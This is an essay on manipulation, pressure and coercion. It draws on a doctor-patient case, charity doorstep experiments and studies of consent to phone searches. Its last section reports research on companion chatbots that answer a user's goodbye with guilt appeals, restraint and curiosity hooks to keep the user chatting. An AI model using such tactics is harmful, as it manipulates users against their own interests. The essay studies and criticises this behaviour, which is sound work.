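The case suggests that influences lie on a scale. Rational persuasion exerts no pressure, coercion exerts a great deal, and manipulation falls in the middle. Joel Feinberg described a longer spectrum, running from compulsion through coercion and manipulation down to persuasion, enticement and simple requests. Marcia Baron writes of manipulative "pressure to acquiesce". According to Cohen, she thinks this pressure differs from a coercive threat mainly in being easier to resist.

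Michael Kligman and Charles Culver add that the influencer stops trying in good faith to convince the target and instead puts pressure on whatever he thinks will move her. On their view, the pressure becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them.

Psychiatry has a similar scale, which *Voluntary in quotation marks* (Potthoff, Gather and colleagues, 2022) attributes to George Szmukler and Paul Appelbaum. It ranks persuasion lowest, followed by interpersonal leverage, inducements and threats. Interpersonal leverage means making one's emotional attitude to someone depend on what they do, so it covers the upset doctor. Szmukler and Appelbaum hold that more pressure needs a stronger justification. This seems sensible, since a doctor might be right to press hard when a diabetic patient wants to stop taking insulin,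 but not when the patient wants to stop taking vitamin tablets.

People who work in mental health disagree about parts of this scale. *Persuasion or coercion?* reports on focus groups with 227 professionals in nine countries. One nurse denied that persuasion is a form of coercion, because patients ought to get information from staff. In *Different forms of informal coercion in psychiatry*, some clinicians said they used leverage almost all the time with patients who trusted them, while others thought it wrong to use the relationship that way. Some worried that it could turn into blackmail. One clinician recalled telling patients who threatened suicide, "I'd be really sad if you took your own life." That is hard to object to, because sadness would be a fitting response to the patient's death, whereas the doctor with the drug may be upset mainly because his patient won't do as he says.

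Potthoff and colleagues interviewed 14 people in Germany who had used mental health services and experienced coercion there. How much pressure they felt depended heavily on how people spoke to them, how good the relationship was, where the conversation took place, and whether both sides understood the disorder the same way. The group was small, but the finding suggests that "I'll be upset" has no fixed place on the scale. The paper also cites surveys in which professionals underestimated the pressure they used, more so as the pressure increased, so the doctor may sincerely believe he only showed concern.

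### Playing on a weakness

On Rudinow's definition, the doctor's pressure is manipulative only if he aims it at a supposed weakness that will leave his patient unable to resist. A doctor who gets upset with everyone who refuses his advice may just be bad-tempered. But if the doctor has noticed that this patient can't bear to displease people in authority and uses that to pressure her, he is manipulating her.

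This explains why manipulation can feel so personal. But the patient in the original case could have resisted, and wanting to get on with one's doctor is hardly a weakness. Greenspan points out that manipulators often rely on traits the target would endorse, such as politeness, sympathy and a sense of responsibility. Nora, for example, relied on Paul's affection for his children. If "weakness" covers traits like these, it covers anything an influencer can use, including a robbery victim's wish to stay alive.

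### The argument from coercion

A robber who demands a man's wallet at gunpoint also relies on his victim to reason well, but that doesn't make the robbery any less wrong. So the fact that the patient weighed the doctor's displeasure and made a sensible choice doesn't show that the doctor did nothing wrong.

This argument defeats one defence of the doctor, but it doesn't show that he did anything wrong. A price tag also engages a shopper's reason, and it wrongs nobody. The doctor could reply that robbery is wrong for reasons that don't apply to him, because he didn't threaten to kill anyone and his patient had a reasonable alternative.

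But suppose the robber's victim refuses and the robber runs away. The victim keeps his wallet and his life, but the robber has still wronged him by making him choose between them, when before he could have had both. At least part of the wrong seems to be that the robber attached a penalty, being shot, to keeping the wallet. The doctor took away the same kind of option, though his patient lost much less. She could previously have refused the drug and kept his goodwill.

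Philosophers writing about coercion have mostly focused on the person threatened. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* traces this approach to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick and distinguishes it from accounts that focus on the coercer. The case of the brave victim is a reason to consider both, because the robber wronged him even though the threat didn't work.

### Threats, warnings and offers

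Some costs of refusing have nothing to do with the influencer. The patient's doctor might say any of the following.

| What the doctor says | What it is | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "If you don't take it, your blood pressure will stay high." | A warning | The cost will follow whatever the doctor wants |
| "If you don't take it, I'll stop treating you." | A threat | The doctor will make her worse off because she refused |
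| "If you take it, I'll ring every week to see how you are." | An offer | Agreeing makes her better off, and refusing leaves her as she was |

A doctor who tells a patient, "If you don't take it, I'll be upset," could be giving a warning or making a threat. He may be predicting a feeling he can't help, or he may be using the feeling to get her to take the drug. One test is whether he would be glad if refusing the drug no longer had a bad consequence for her. A doctor who warns a patient about high blood pressure would be delighted if it came down by itself. But a doctor who is using his displeasure wouldn't want her to stop minding it, because then she would refuse the drug.

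Whether the doctor is making a threat or an offer also depends on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose he is curt with everyone except patients who follow his advice. Compared with his usual behaviour, he is offering this patient friendliness in return for taking the drug, but compared with the courtesy doctors owe all their patients, he is threatening to withhold that courtesy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* lists Alan Wertheimer among several philosophers who use moral baselines, and adds that he thought the choice of baseline depends on what is at issue. A moral baseline seems right for deciding whether the doctor wronged his patient, because otherwise he could turn a threat into an offer by being rude to everyone first.

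Cohen gives the example "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" Depending on small differences in context, this can be rational persuasion that reminds someone of the consequences of his choice, or manipulative pressure, or coercion. If a woman has supported her partner for six years and has honestly concluded that she can't go on, she is telling him something he needs to know. If she has no intention of leaving but knows that the thought makes him panic, she is manipulating him. If he would lose his home and his right to stay in the country if she left, her threat may be coercion.

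The honest version shows that attaching an unwelcome consequence to someone's choice isn't always wrong. Her partner would lose her because of a decision she has made, but she is entitled to make it.

In *On the Immorality of Threatening*, Anderson argues that it is inadequate to explain threats as wrong only if the threatened act is wrong. He attributes the most explicit version of this explanation to Mitchell Berman. Anderson compares bluffs with false warnings. A credible bluff about harming someone is likely to be worse than a false warning about harm from another source, and wrong in a different way. Suppose one doctor falsely tells a patient that she will have a stroke without the drug, and another falsely says that he will stop treating her if she refuses it. Both lie to frighten her, but only the second presents himself as the person who will make her suffer for refusing.

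There is nothing wrong with the doctor being upset. If a threat could only be as bad as the threatened act, it would never be wrong for him to threaten his patient with his displeasure. Anderson's argument lets us say that he is allowed to be upset but shouldn't use his displeasure to pressure the patient.

### A punch and a million dollars

Cohen tests the scale of pressure with two cases in which someone wants your shoes. In one, a gang member in an alley tells you to hand them over or he will beat you up. In the other, a rich man who likes to toy with people offers you a million dollars for them on the spot. You may well find the money harder to resist than the threat. Yet most people would call the threat coercive and the offer manipulative, and they would treat only your consent to the rich man as valid. So coercion can involve less pressure than manipulation, contrary to the scale.

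A defender of the scale could answer that only penalties count as pressure. Turning down the million leaves you no worse off than before, while refusing the gang member gets you hurt. The punch then ranks higher than the million, as it should. Kligman and Culver would have to change their definition of coercion, since it would also be unreasonable to expect a rational person to turn down a million dollars for some shoes. The defender would also have to give up the claim that the rich man exerts manipulative pressure. That isn't a great loss, because it's doubtful that someone manipulates you by openly making a real offer, however unpleasant his motives.

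Cohen has another pair of examples in which both influences are penalties. Withdrawing encouragement can affect someone as strongly as withdrawing welfare support, or more, but people are much more likely to call the first manipulative and the second coercive. The defender could say that the scale should measure what we can reasonably expect people to put up with, rather than how much a penalty hurts. We can expect an adult to manage without encouragement, but not without food.

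That seems right, but it changes what the scale measures, which now depends on a judgement about what people should have to bear. Even with that judgement, we can't tell whether the influence is wrong. The state threatens burglars with prison, which is far worse than a doctor's displeasure, and most people think the threat is justified.

Cohen also objects that many manipulations involve no pressure, such as mentioning an option first to make people more likely to choose it. This objection is weaker because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, most writers who describe manipulation as pressure mean only that some manipulation involves pressure.

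Cohen mentions two possible thresholds for coercion, the point at which pressure becomes irresistible and the point at which responsibility shifts to the influencer. Responsibility can shift even when the pressure is resistible, which also makes it hard to say where coercion begins. A boxer could probably resist a small mugger with a penknife, but if he hands over his wallet, we still hold the mugger responsible.

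In *Is the continuum of coercion in psychiatry really a continuum?*, Golay, Silva and colleagues (2024) tested the usual ranking with data from 456 psychiatric patients in French-speaking Switzerland. They asked whether patients had experienced formal coercion, such as involuntary admission to hospital, and whether anyone had made money, housing, leniency from the courts or custody of children depend on accepting treatment. Formal coercion was reported by 58.6% of patients, pressure over housing by 23.0%, over money by 10.3%, over criminal justice by 10.3% and over children by 6.8%.

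The researchers used a statistical model that treats less frequently reported measures as more severe. It ranked formal coercion as the least severe and pressure over children as the most severe, whereas the usual continuum ranks formal coercion as the most severe. But the researchers inferred severity from the pattern of use and didn't ask patients how bad each experience was. Rarity is a poor guide to that, since pressure over children can only be used on patients who have them. The model, which assumes a single continuum, fitted the data satisfactorily, so the result challenges the usual order more than the idea of a scale. Still, it's easy to believe that a mother would rather spend a month in hospital against her will than lose her children.

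### What the patient can complain about

The doctor's fault might lie in his character. Baron, in *Manipulativeness*, follows Aristotle in placing virtue between two extremes. One extreme is manipulativeness, and people at the other keep helpful advice to themselves or let a drunk guest drive home. A doctor who shrugged and wrote "declined" in the notes would be close to the second extreme. A better doctor would say plainly that he thought his patient was making a mistake, and ask what worried her.

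Cohen quotes Baron's remark that manipulativeness can reflect "an impatience over the nuisance of having to treat them as rational". This fits a busy doctor who finds it quicker to look annoyed than to explain the drug again, and the criticism applies even if the patient reasoned well. But it is mainly a criticism of the doctor's character, and the patient may want to know whether he wronged her in this consultation.

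A more direct explanation is that he attached a penalty to refusal that he had no right to impose. Friends are largely free to decide whom to be warm to. Doctors are less free at work, because patients are entitled to proper care and courtesy whether or not they take the advice. If he made these depend on her taking the drug, he put a condition on something she was already entitled to. If he only let some honest disappointment show, she has much less to complain about.

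Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, holds that wrongful manipulation is wrong because it infringes some other right, and rejects the view that it is wrong because it bypasses or damages reasoning. Parmer reports several of her counterexamples to that view. A basketball player taunts an opponent into making risky plays. A saleswoman shows a customer expensive suits first so that he will pay more for a sweater. Gibert thinks that neither wrongs the target, although both make his reasoning worse. She also thinks it permissible to play on a man's ego in a negotiation, but not to bring up sensitive information so that he is too ashamed to negotiate well.

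Gibert could best explain the wrong done to the patient by appealing to a right to refuse treatment without suffering a penalty for it. The right to give or refuse consent freely is the more obvious choice, but medical ethicists often say that free consent must not result from manipulation, and Gibert wants to explain the wrong without relying on a right against manipulation. Many people already accept a right to refuse treatment without penalty, so the patient should be one of her easier cases. But she excludes influence that provides additional reasons, and taken literally, this exclusion would clear the doctor just as it would clear Irving.

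Parmer objects that Gibert has no general theory of the rights she relies on, so she has to pick them case by case. He thinks manipulation is wrong by default, but the conventions of games, legal disputes and business negotiations can permit it. A medical consultation isn't a contest, so on his view the patient could complain simply that the doctor manipulated her.

Greenspan compares manipulation to price-fixing because, she says, the manipulator sets unfair terms of social exchange, taking more than a fair share of power over the other person's choice. The doctor already has power through his expertise and control over prescriptions, and his mood gives him more. She adds that manipulators often leave the terms unspoken, which makes them hard to challenge. She describes a boss who presents every unpleasant task as an alternative to something worse and expects his staff to treat him as a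 benefactor. The doctor doesn't have to say that he will be colder to patients who refuse. If this patient objects, he can reply that he is only worried about her health.

On Greenspan's account, a person can also complain about pressure that fails. She imagines an administrator who raises serious matters just before a colleague has to teach, and who looks so agitated that the colleague feels hurried too. After a while, the colleague recognises the tactic and stops agreeing on the spot. Greenspan thinks the administrator still violates the colleague's autonomy by distracting him, even though he knows enough to dismiss the distraction. By the same reasoning, the patient could see what her doctor was doing, refuse the drug, and still have a complaint.

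She can also stop trusting him. Greenspan notes that manipulators need some trust to continue, and that the people they manipulate can withhold it. A patient who has learned that disagreement makes her doctor angry might tell him she is taking her pills when she isn't, which should worry him even if he cares only about her blood pressure.

On Greenspan's view, people can also permit some manipulation. If the patient had asked the doctor to be stern with her about smoking, she could hardly object when he was. Manipulation may also make up for existing unfairness, as when a patient bursts into tears at the reception desk because nobody will answer the telephone. It remains unclear how much power over someone's choice is a fair share. We seem to need some idea of how doctors may treat patients before we can call this doctor's terms unfair.

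In the abstract for the Society for Applied Philosophy conference, Sean Aas agrees with Gibert that it isn't always wrong to bypass someone's reasoning or even to make it worse, at least where people have adequate defences. He proposes a right to mental integrity that, much like our rights against bodily intrusion, would protect people from intrusions that neither consent nor morally authoritative social conventions permit.

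Whether the doctor infringed this right would depend largely on whether he overwhelmed the patient's defences, as Aas thinks some salespeople do to their customers. The patient Faden and her co-authors describe could have refused, so he may not have infringed it. But someone who is ill and frightened has weaker defences than someone buying a car. A patient who asks for medical advice also allows the doctor to argue with her, but not obviously to intimidate her.

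The doctor could avoid most of these complaints by telling her, and meaning it, that he would be disappointed if she refused but would look after her just as well. She might still take the drug to please him, but she would no longer have to worry that refusing would affect her care.

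## A fundraiser at the door and a request for an unlocked phone: what people know about the pressure on them

A philosopher can stipulate that a patient foresaw her doctor's displeasure, weighed it and chose sensibly. With real people we have to infer this from what they do, and the evidence seems mixed. People who know that a charity collector is coming often avoid her, which suggests that they foresee the pressure and count it as a drawback of refusing. But when experimenters ask people to hand over their unlocked phones, nearly everyone does, although most people who only imagine the request say they would refuse. This suggests that people don't know how hard it is to refuse.

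### A flyer on the doorknob

In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) describe a door-to-door collection they ran in 2008 among 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago. Some collectors asked for money for a well-liked local children's hospital, and others for a hurricane research centre in another state. Some households had no warning, while others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving a one-hour window for the visit. Some of these flyers also had a box to tick if the household didn't want to be disturbed, and collectors skipped any house that had ticked it.

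If people give because they care about the cause or enjoy giving, a warning of a fundraiser's visit should make them more likely to be home, and anyone who has to go out can post a cheque. If they give because refusing someone face to face is unpleasant, a warning lets them avoid that by not answering the door.

Without a flyer, about 41% of households opened the door. The share fell to about 37% with the plain flyer and 32% with the box. The plain flyer did not clearly change the share that gave. The box reduced that share by 28% for the hospital, from a baseline of 7%, and by 40% for the hurricane centre, from a baseline of 5%. Almost all of the drop was in gifts of $10 or less. Only one of 7,668 households gave by post or online.

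The evidence on giving is weaker than the evidence on door-opening. In the raw figures, slightly more households gave to the hospital with the box (7.9%) than without a flyer (6.8%). A drop in giving appears only after the researchers adjust for differences between collectors, days and towns. They were right to adjust, because they didn't run every version of the visit in every period, but the drop for the hospital alone is not statistically significant. The fall in door-opening with the box is significant for each charity separately.

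About 12% of households ticked the box for the hospital and 10% for the hurricane centre. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that only 34% of households noticed the flyer and remembered it. If 41% of those would otherwise have opened the door, only about 14% of all households both remembered the flyer and would otherwise have met a collector. If all the ticks came from this group, about 85% of its households ticked the box for the hospital and about 70% for the hurricane centre.

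A dislike of spending time with strangers on the doorstep probably doesn't explain what these people did, because those who wanted to help could have posted a cheque and practically nobody did. They probably didn't take the flyer as a sign of a second-rate charity either, since that should have reduced large gifts as well as small ones.

### What it costs to say no

To put a figure on the pressure, DellaVigna and colleagues use a model in which a person at the door chooses the gift that is best for her overall. If she gives g dollars out of her wealth W, her utility is

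W − g + a × log(Γ + g) − S × (10 − g).

Here a measures how much she cares about giving to the charity, and Γ determines how quickly the satisfaction of giving tails off. The last term is the social cost of giving too little. It is highest if she gives nothing, and it falls to zero at $10, the median gift. The researchers fitted the model to data from the collection and from a companion experiment that offered people up to $10 to answer a survey. They estimated the cost of giving nothing at $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the hurricane centre, though the lower figure is only marginally distinguishable from zero.

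Using the hospital's figures, each dollar a person gives, up to ten, spares her 37.5 cents' worth of awkwardness. Someone who doesn't care about the hospital at all should therefore refuse, because she would pay a dollar to avoid 37.5 cents' worth of awkwardness. The researchers estimate that about 75% of people are in this position. The pressure changes what people do only if they already care somewhat.

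Suppose Ruth cares a fair amount about the hospital (a = 10 and Γ = 10.6, the researchers' estimate). Giving $5 then brings her $3.86 worth of satisfaction.

| | Ruth gives $5 | Ruth gives nothing | Ruth keeps the door shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | −$5.00 | $0 | $0 |
| Satisfaction from giving | +$3.86 | $0 | $0 |
| Awkwardness | −$1.88 | −$3.75 | $0 |
| Total | −$3.02 | −$3.75 | $0 |

Ruth wouldn't mail the hospital $5, because the gift is worth less to her than the money. But once she has opened the door, giving is worth 73 cents more to her than refusing. She reasons correctly and still ends up worse off than if nobody had knocked, as Paul did after Nora asked the children about camping.

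DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that about half of the donors would have preferred no visit. But most donors weren't quite like Ruth, since about three quarters of those who gave to the hospital would have given something without any pressure. Many of them gave more than they would have liked because of the pressure. On average, a visit for the hospital cost a household the equivalent of $1.10 and raised 24 cents after the collector's wages.

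All this describes how pressure would work if it entered deliberation as a cost. It doesn't show that pressure works this way, because the researchers assume from the start that people know their own preferences and rationally anticipate how they will respond to pressure. Suppose Ruth instead gets flustered at the door and gives $5 against her own judgement. If she knows this about herself, she has just as much reason to tick the box. DellaVigna and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. If people like giving when they are face to face with a collector but not when they are reading a flyer, the estimates capture only their preferences when reading the flyer. A model with no social pressure fits the data more than four times worse, but that doesn't show how well a model in which people give in irrationally would fit.

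### Another way into the supermarket

In *Avoiding the Ask*, Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman (2017) take more seriously the possibility that people give against their own plans. Over four days in December 2009, they placed Salvation Army bell ringers at one or both main doors of a supermarket near Boston. Sometimes the bell ringers only rang their bells. At other times they also tried to make eye contact and said, "Hi, how are you? Merry Christmas. Please give today."

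Those few words gave shoppers no new information about the charity, but with a bell ringer at one door, they increased the number of givers by 55% and the amount given by 69%. They also led between 25% and 33% of the people who would have used that door to go in or out another way, while hardly anyone avoided a silent bell ringer.

The researchers had to infer part of this avoidance because they hadn't counted shoppers entering through a recycling area around the corner, an entrance they learned about only afterwards. They inferred it from a drop of about 16% in traffic through the two main doors when bell ringers spoke. In 2013 they counted shoppers again on the same weekdays and at the same hours, with no bell ringers, and traffic through the main doors hardly varied. That makes it unlikely that the spoken requests just happened to fall at quiet times.

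A shopper might avoid the bell ringer because she would refuse and feel guilty, or because she expects to give more than she thinks she should. Andreoni and colleagues compare the second kind of shopper to someone who stays away from chocolate cake because she knows she will eat it. For her, the request is "a cue that triggers suboptimal deviations in giving behavior" rather than a burden. This is close to Noggle's view that pressure works through akrasia, except that the shopper anticipates her weakness and avoids the request.

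If they couldn't get away, the first kind of shopper would refuse and the second would give. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that most avoiders would have refused. The bell ringer at the first door raised at least as much alone as when a colleague was covering the second. She should have raised very little alone if most giving had come from people who would rather have escaped, since her door was easy to avoid. So most avoiders seem to have weighed guilt as an unpleasant consequence of refusing, as Sam may have done when he cancelled his walk. The conclusion is tentative, because some shoppers may have gone out of their way to give, and their gifts would hide the loss of gifts from people who stayed away.

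Using the recycling entrance meant walking about 70 extra feet. That takes 16 seconds, which are worth about 8 cents at the local average wage of $18 an hour. This is far less than $3.75, but it is a minimum, since some people who took the detour might have been willing to walk much further. It is also easier to hurry past a bell ringer than to close a door in someone's face.

Andreoni and colleagues also report a 2015 replication in Anchorage, Alaska, where Hannah Trachtman and others had solicitors sell $1 buttons for a kidney disease charity outside a supermarket. Shoppers avoided the solicitors when the temperature was just above freezing but stopped doing so in severe cold. This is good evidence of deliberation, because people who weigh the unpleasantness of a request against the trouble of avoiding it should avoid it less when the trouble increases. But they do this weighing in the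 car park, so the result doesn't show how they decide once someone has looked them in the eye and asked.

### Handing over a phone

Shoppers who avoid a bell ringer have at least some idea of how they will feel, but people seem to know much less about how they would respond to a request to search their phones. Roseanna Sommers, a legal scholar, and Vanessa Bohns, who studies organisational behaviour, examined this in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, published in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2019. According to *It's Time to Reconsider Consent Searches* in Criminal Legal News, they asked two groups of about 100 people to unlock their phones and allow a search, and 97% of one and 90% of the other agreed. In two other groups, 86% and 88% predicted that a reasonable person would refuse.

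The question matters in American law because police often rely on people's consent to search them without a warrant, and that consent must be voluntary. Sommers and Bohns wrote in a newspaper article about their findings that the pressure needed to make people comply is "shockingly minimal". The article appears in the University of Chicago Law School's *Roseanna Sommers on Consent, Privacy, and the Psychology of Compliance*.

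Some of the gap might come from the words "a reasonable person", since someone could say that a reasonable person would refuse and mean that people ought to refuse. But in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, Sommers and Bohns (2024) also asked people what they themselves would do. Only 27% said they would let an experimenter take their unlocked phone and read their web search history, while 92% of those actually asked complied. The gap was similar for requests to search people's bags, and it persisted in a more representative sample, even when the researchers paid people for accurate predictions.

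People underestimated how many others would hand over an unlocked phone, even after being asked for their own. Greco (2024) reports in *Citizens found to often act against self-interest in granting police consent* that people who only imagined the request guessed on average that 44% of participants would agree, while those who had faced it guessed 67%. In fact, 95% agreed. Bohns also expected the request to fail, but two weeks passed before anyone refused.

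People may comply with a request even when they know they can refuse. Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*, report that in earlier phone studies, telling participants they could refuse without penalty didn't make them feel freer to refuse. They also cite research in which adding that someone is free to say no made people more likely to comply. In their view, such assurances address the wrong worry, because a participant may believe that refusing won't affect her payment and still not know how to refuse without seeming rude or suspicious.

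So they tried giving people a way to refuse. In both main experiments, an experimenter asked participants to unlock their phones and let the experimenter take the phones out of the room. Some participants were told that they could refuse, and others were given a phrase they could use, such as "I'd rather not."

| | Told they could refuse | Given words for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Felt freedom to refuse, first experiment (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.71 |
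| Complied, first experiment | 80% | 70% |
| Felt freedom to refuse, second experiment (1 to 7) | 4.51 | 4.83 |
| Complied, second experiment | 83% | 78% |

The words made people feel somewhat freer. Slightly fewer people complied, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a pilot with 38 people, 58% complied with the words and 95% without them, and including the pilot makes the overall effect on compliance significant. Schlund and colleagues left it out of their main analysis because very small samples can mislead, and they think any effect on behaviour is probably small.

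Like students in the laboratory, drivers stopped by police usually agree to a search. IFEX, a network of free-expression organisations, cites figures from Illinois traffic stops between 2015 and 2018 in which about 85% of white drivers and 88% of minority drivers consented. These drivers had more to fear than seeming rude, so we can't tell from the figures how much of their compliance came from ordinary social pressure.

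Pressure doesn't always work this well. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) used language models to label the tactics in 1,017 conversations about donating to charity. People donated in 33% of the conversations in which the persuader tried to make them feel guilty and in 56% of the others. This is only a correlation, and persuaders may have turned to guilt after other appeals had failed. But it is a reason not to expect 90% compliance from every kind of pressure, including a chatbot asking a user not to log off.

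### Who is making the mistake

The gap between 27% and 92% means that most people who imagine the request are wrong about what they would do. But the people who comply may still be reasoning well. Suppose that letting someone look through your phone is as bad as losing $4. A person at home imagines that refusing would be as unpleasant as losing $2, so she says she would refuse. In the room, with an experimenter holding out a basket, she finds that refusing would feel as bad as losing $6, so she hands over the phone. She compares the two options correctly both times, and she has better information when she complies.

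Bohns views the compliance less charitably, saying that "people are going against their preferences", and participants do report that they would have preferred not to comply. But Ruth would have preferred to keep her $5, and a robbery victim would prefer to keep his wallet. Someone can dislike what she is doing and still judge it better than the alternative. To show akrasia, we would need to know that participants thought refusing was better even after taking the awkwardness into account.

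More worryingly, Greco reports that people who faced the request described more "mindlessness" than others predicted. Perhaps some of them handed over the phone before thinking about whether to. That would be closer to bypassing in the strict sense than anything Irving does to Tonya, although they still had to understand the request and unlock the phone. But they were describing their state of mind afterwards, and it is comfortable to say "I wasn't really thinking" after letting a stranger see your search history. Even if they weren't thinking, they may have complied out of a good habit. Cohen argues that sensible people are ready to yield to some social pressure without calculating, and students have reasons to trust an experimenter at their own university that they wouldn't have with a stranger in the street.

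Another test is whether compliance changes with what is at stake, as avoidance changed with the weather in Anchorage. If people were weighing up the request, they should refuse more often when it is more intrusive. Yet 92% agreed even when the experimenters wanted to read their search histories, about the same as in the 2019 studies. This suggests that they weren't weighing it very carefully, although the comparison is between different experiments with different participants. People may also weigh the intrusion but find refusing so awkward that they agree to anything researchers have asked for so far.

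### Knowing that it will be unpleasant

The finding that some households hid from collectors is fairly easy to reconcile with the finding that people wrongly thought they would refuse to hand over their phones. People who tick a box on a flyer to avoid a fundraiser's visit need to expect only that the visit will be unpleasant, and they can do that without knowing whether they would give in. A man might tick the box because he is sure he would refuse and doesn't want the bother, when in fact he would have given $10.

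Experience probably matters too. In the survey by DellaVigna and colleagues, 76% of respondents said that a charity collector had come to their door at least once in the past year, and 48% said at least three times. Most of those people would remember how it felt. Most people have never had a stranger ask for their unlocked phone, so they have to imagine it, and they probably think more about their privacy than about the look on the experimenter's face.

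If people also underestimate how hard it is to refuse a collector, some of those who opened the door after seeing the flyer expected to say "no, thank you" and found that they couldn't. In that case the $3.75 estimate may be too low, because it depends partly on how many people stayed away, and people who underestimate the pressure are less likely to stay away.

As Noggle pointed out, pressure isn't covert just because someone misjudges how strongly it will affect her. Still, an influencer can exploit the mistake. A salesman who says "just let me come in for five minutes, you can always say no" is telling the truth, but he may know much better than the householder how often people say no.

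### Four people who each give $5

Neither kind of experiment can show how someone who complied was reasoning. Suppose a collector gets $5 from each of four neighbours. Ruth gives because she thinks it is better than the awkwardness of refusing. Hugh thinks he should refuse, even counting the awkwardness, but gives anyway. Leila had never thought about the hospital, and the collector makes her realise that sick children deserve $5 of her money. Omar always gives $5 to anyone who knocks, and does so without thinking about it. Only Hugh is akratic, but the collector records the same $5 donation for all four.

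Schlund and colleagues asked participants how easy it was to refuse, how comfortable it felt and how free they were to do it. Those questions wouldn't distinguish these people either, because Ruth and Hugh might both answer that refusing was very difficult. From their answers we would learn how much pressure they felt, but not whether they judged well under it.

A better test might let donors cancel their gifts by text message the next morning, without anyone finding out. Leila would probably let hers stand. Ruth and Hugh would both cancel, because the collector has gone and neither of them wanted to give the money. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask each of them at the door what it would be best to do, given how bad refusing will feel. Ruth would say "give" and Hugh would say "refuse". But saying the answer out loud may make it easier to act on, so asking the question could remove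 the weakness the test is meant to detect.

### Giving people a way out

Ruth may have a complaint even though she reasoned well, since the visit left her worse off and the charity could have warned her. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that a flyer with a box would cut the average cost to a household of a visit from the hospital's fundraisers from $1.10 to 56 cents. They also estimate that the hospital would raise 29 cents per household after costs instead of 24, because people who like giving can arrange to be in and collectors don't waste time on people who don't like giving.

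However, the benefit to the hospital is a prediction of their model. In the actual collection, the two charities together received about 30 cents less per household with the box, a drop that was only marginally significant. *It’s me again… Ask Avoidance and the Dynamics of Charitable Giving* reports a more encouraging result from a laboratory experiment. Letting people avoid repeated requests didn't reduce donations, perhaps because they were grateful for the option and gave more in return.

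If charities can offer a way out at little cost, they have less excuse for not doing so. That doesn't mean the collector wronged Ruth by knocking. Unlike Irving, a collector who smiles and says "no problem" attaches no penalty to refusal, and Ruth may have given much of her $3.75 because of her own good manners. But a charity that sends collectors to doorsteps because people find it hard to refuse them there is relying on those manners, much as Nora relied on Paul's affection for his children.

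## Companion chatbots that plead with users not to leave

A companion chatbot may respond to a goodbye by asking the user to stay, whereas a charity collector who hears "no" usually goes on to the next house. Suppose Priya writes that she is going to bed, and the chatbot replies that it will be lonely without her, or that leaving so soon is unkind. The pressure is open, and she can escape it by closing the app. But her case is more complicated than Sam's, because he knew that his mother had feelings and Priya doesn't know whether the chatbot does.

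De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured how often companion chatbots try to keep users from leaving. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six companion apps, sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" after four exchanges, and recorded the reply. On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies contained at least one tactic that they classed as emotional manipulation. The share was 13.5% on Chai, 26.5% on Character.ai, 31% on Replika, 57% on Talkie and 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, produced no such replies, and including it lowers the overall share to about 31%.

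Some of the manipulative replies combined tactics. The most common tactic, used in 34% of them, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Another 21% implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, 20% pressed the user with questions, and 16% hinted at something the user would miss. In 13% the chatbot described holding the user back, and 3% ignored the goodbye. A plea like the one Priya received therefore followed about 8 in every 100 goodbyes on the five apps.

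The two coders agreed almost perfectly, but that shows only that they applied their categories consistently. One category covers replies like "You're leaving already?", which any host might say at the door. Without that category, about a quarter of the replies on the five apps would still count as manipulative. The character the user was talking to also matters. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and someone who chooses to chat with a possessive boyfriend may expect him to cling, much as a patient can ask her doctor to be stern.

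### Twenty-six more seconds

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a GPT-4 chatbot, and then told them to choose and send a ready-made goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five replies taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. For each tactic, the researchers also coded about 50 conversations in which the participant had written back.

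| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages afterwards | Average seconds afterwards | Polite | Curious | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | 0.23 | 16 | not coded | not coded | not coded |
| Curiosity hook: "I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 22% | 100% | 4% |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 1.59 | 63 | 44% | 13% | 33% |
| Demand: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 39% | 24% | 11% |
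| Too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 55% | 11% | 6% |
| Guilt appeal: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 54% | 2% | 21% |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the friendly farewell did. The paper's headline figure, a 14-fold rise in messages, comes from the curiosity hook alone. The guilt appeal raised the average to just under one message and kept people about 26 seconds longer. That is little time to lose in one evening, though it could add up for someone who says goodbye every night.

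Comparing the tactics with a friendly farewell probably overstates their effect. The farewell completes the goodbye, while the other replies leave something unanswered, and people don't usually leave in the middle of an exchange. About three quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, so some of them may just have been finishing the goodbye. A better comparison would be a reply that keeps the conversation open without pressing the user to stay, such as a question about their plans for tomorrow.

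### Anger, curiosity and good manners

To test why people had stayed, De Freitas and colleagues asked participants after the chat to rate how angry, curious and guilty the reply had made them, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not the extra time. Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect on messages, words and time. Under the guilt appeal, curiosity worked in the opposite direction, perhaps because the neediness put people off. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained any of the effects.

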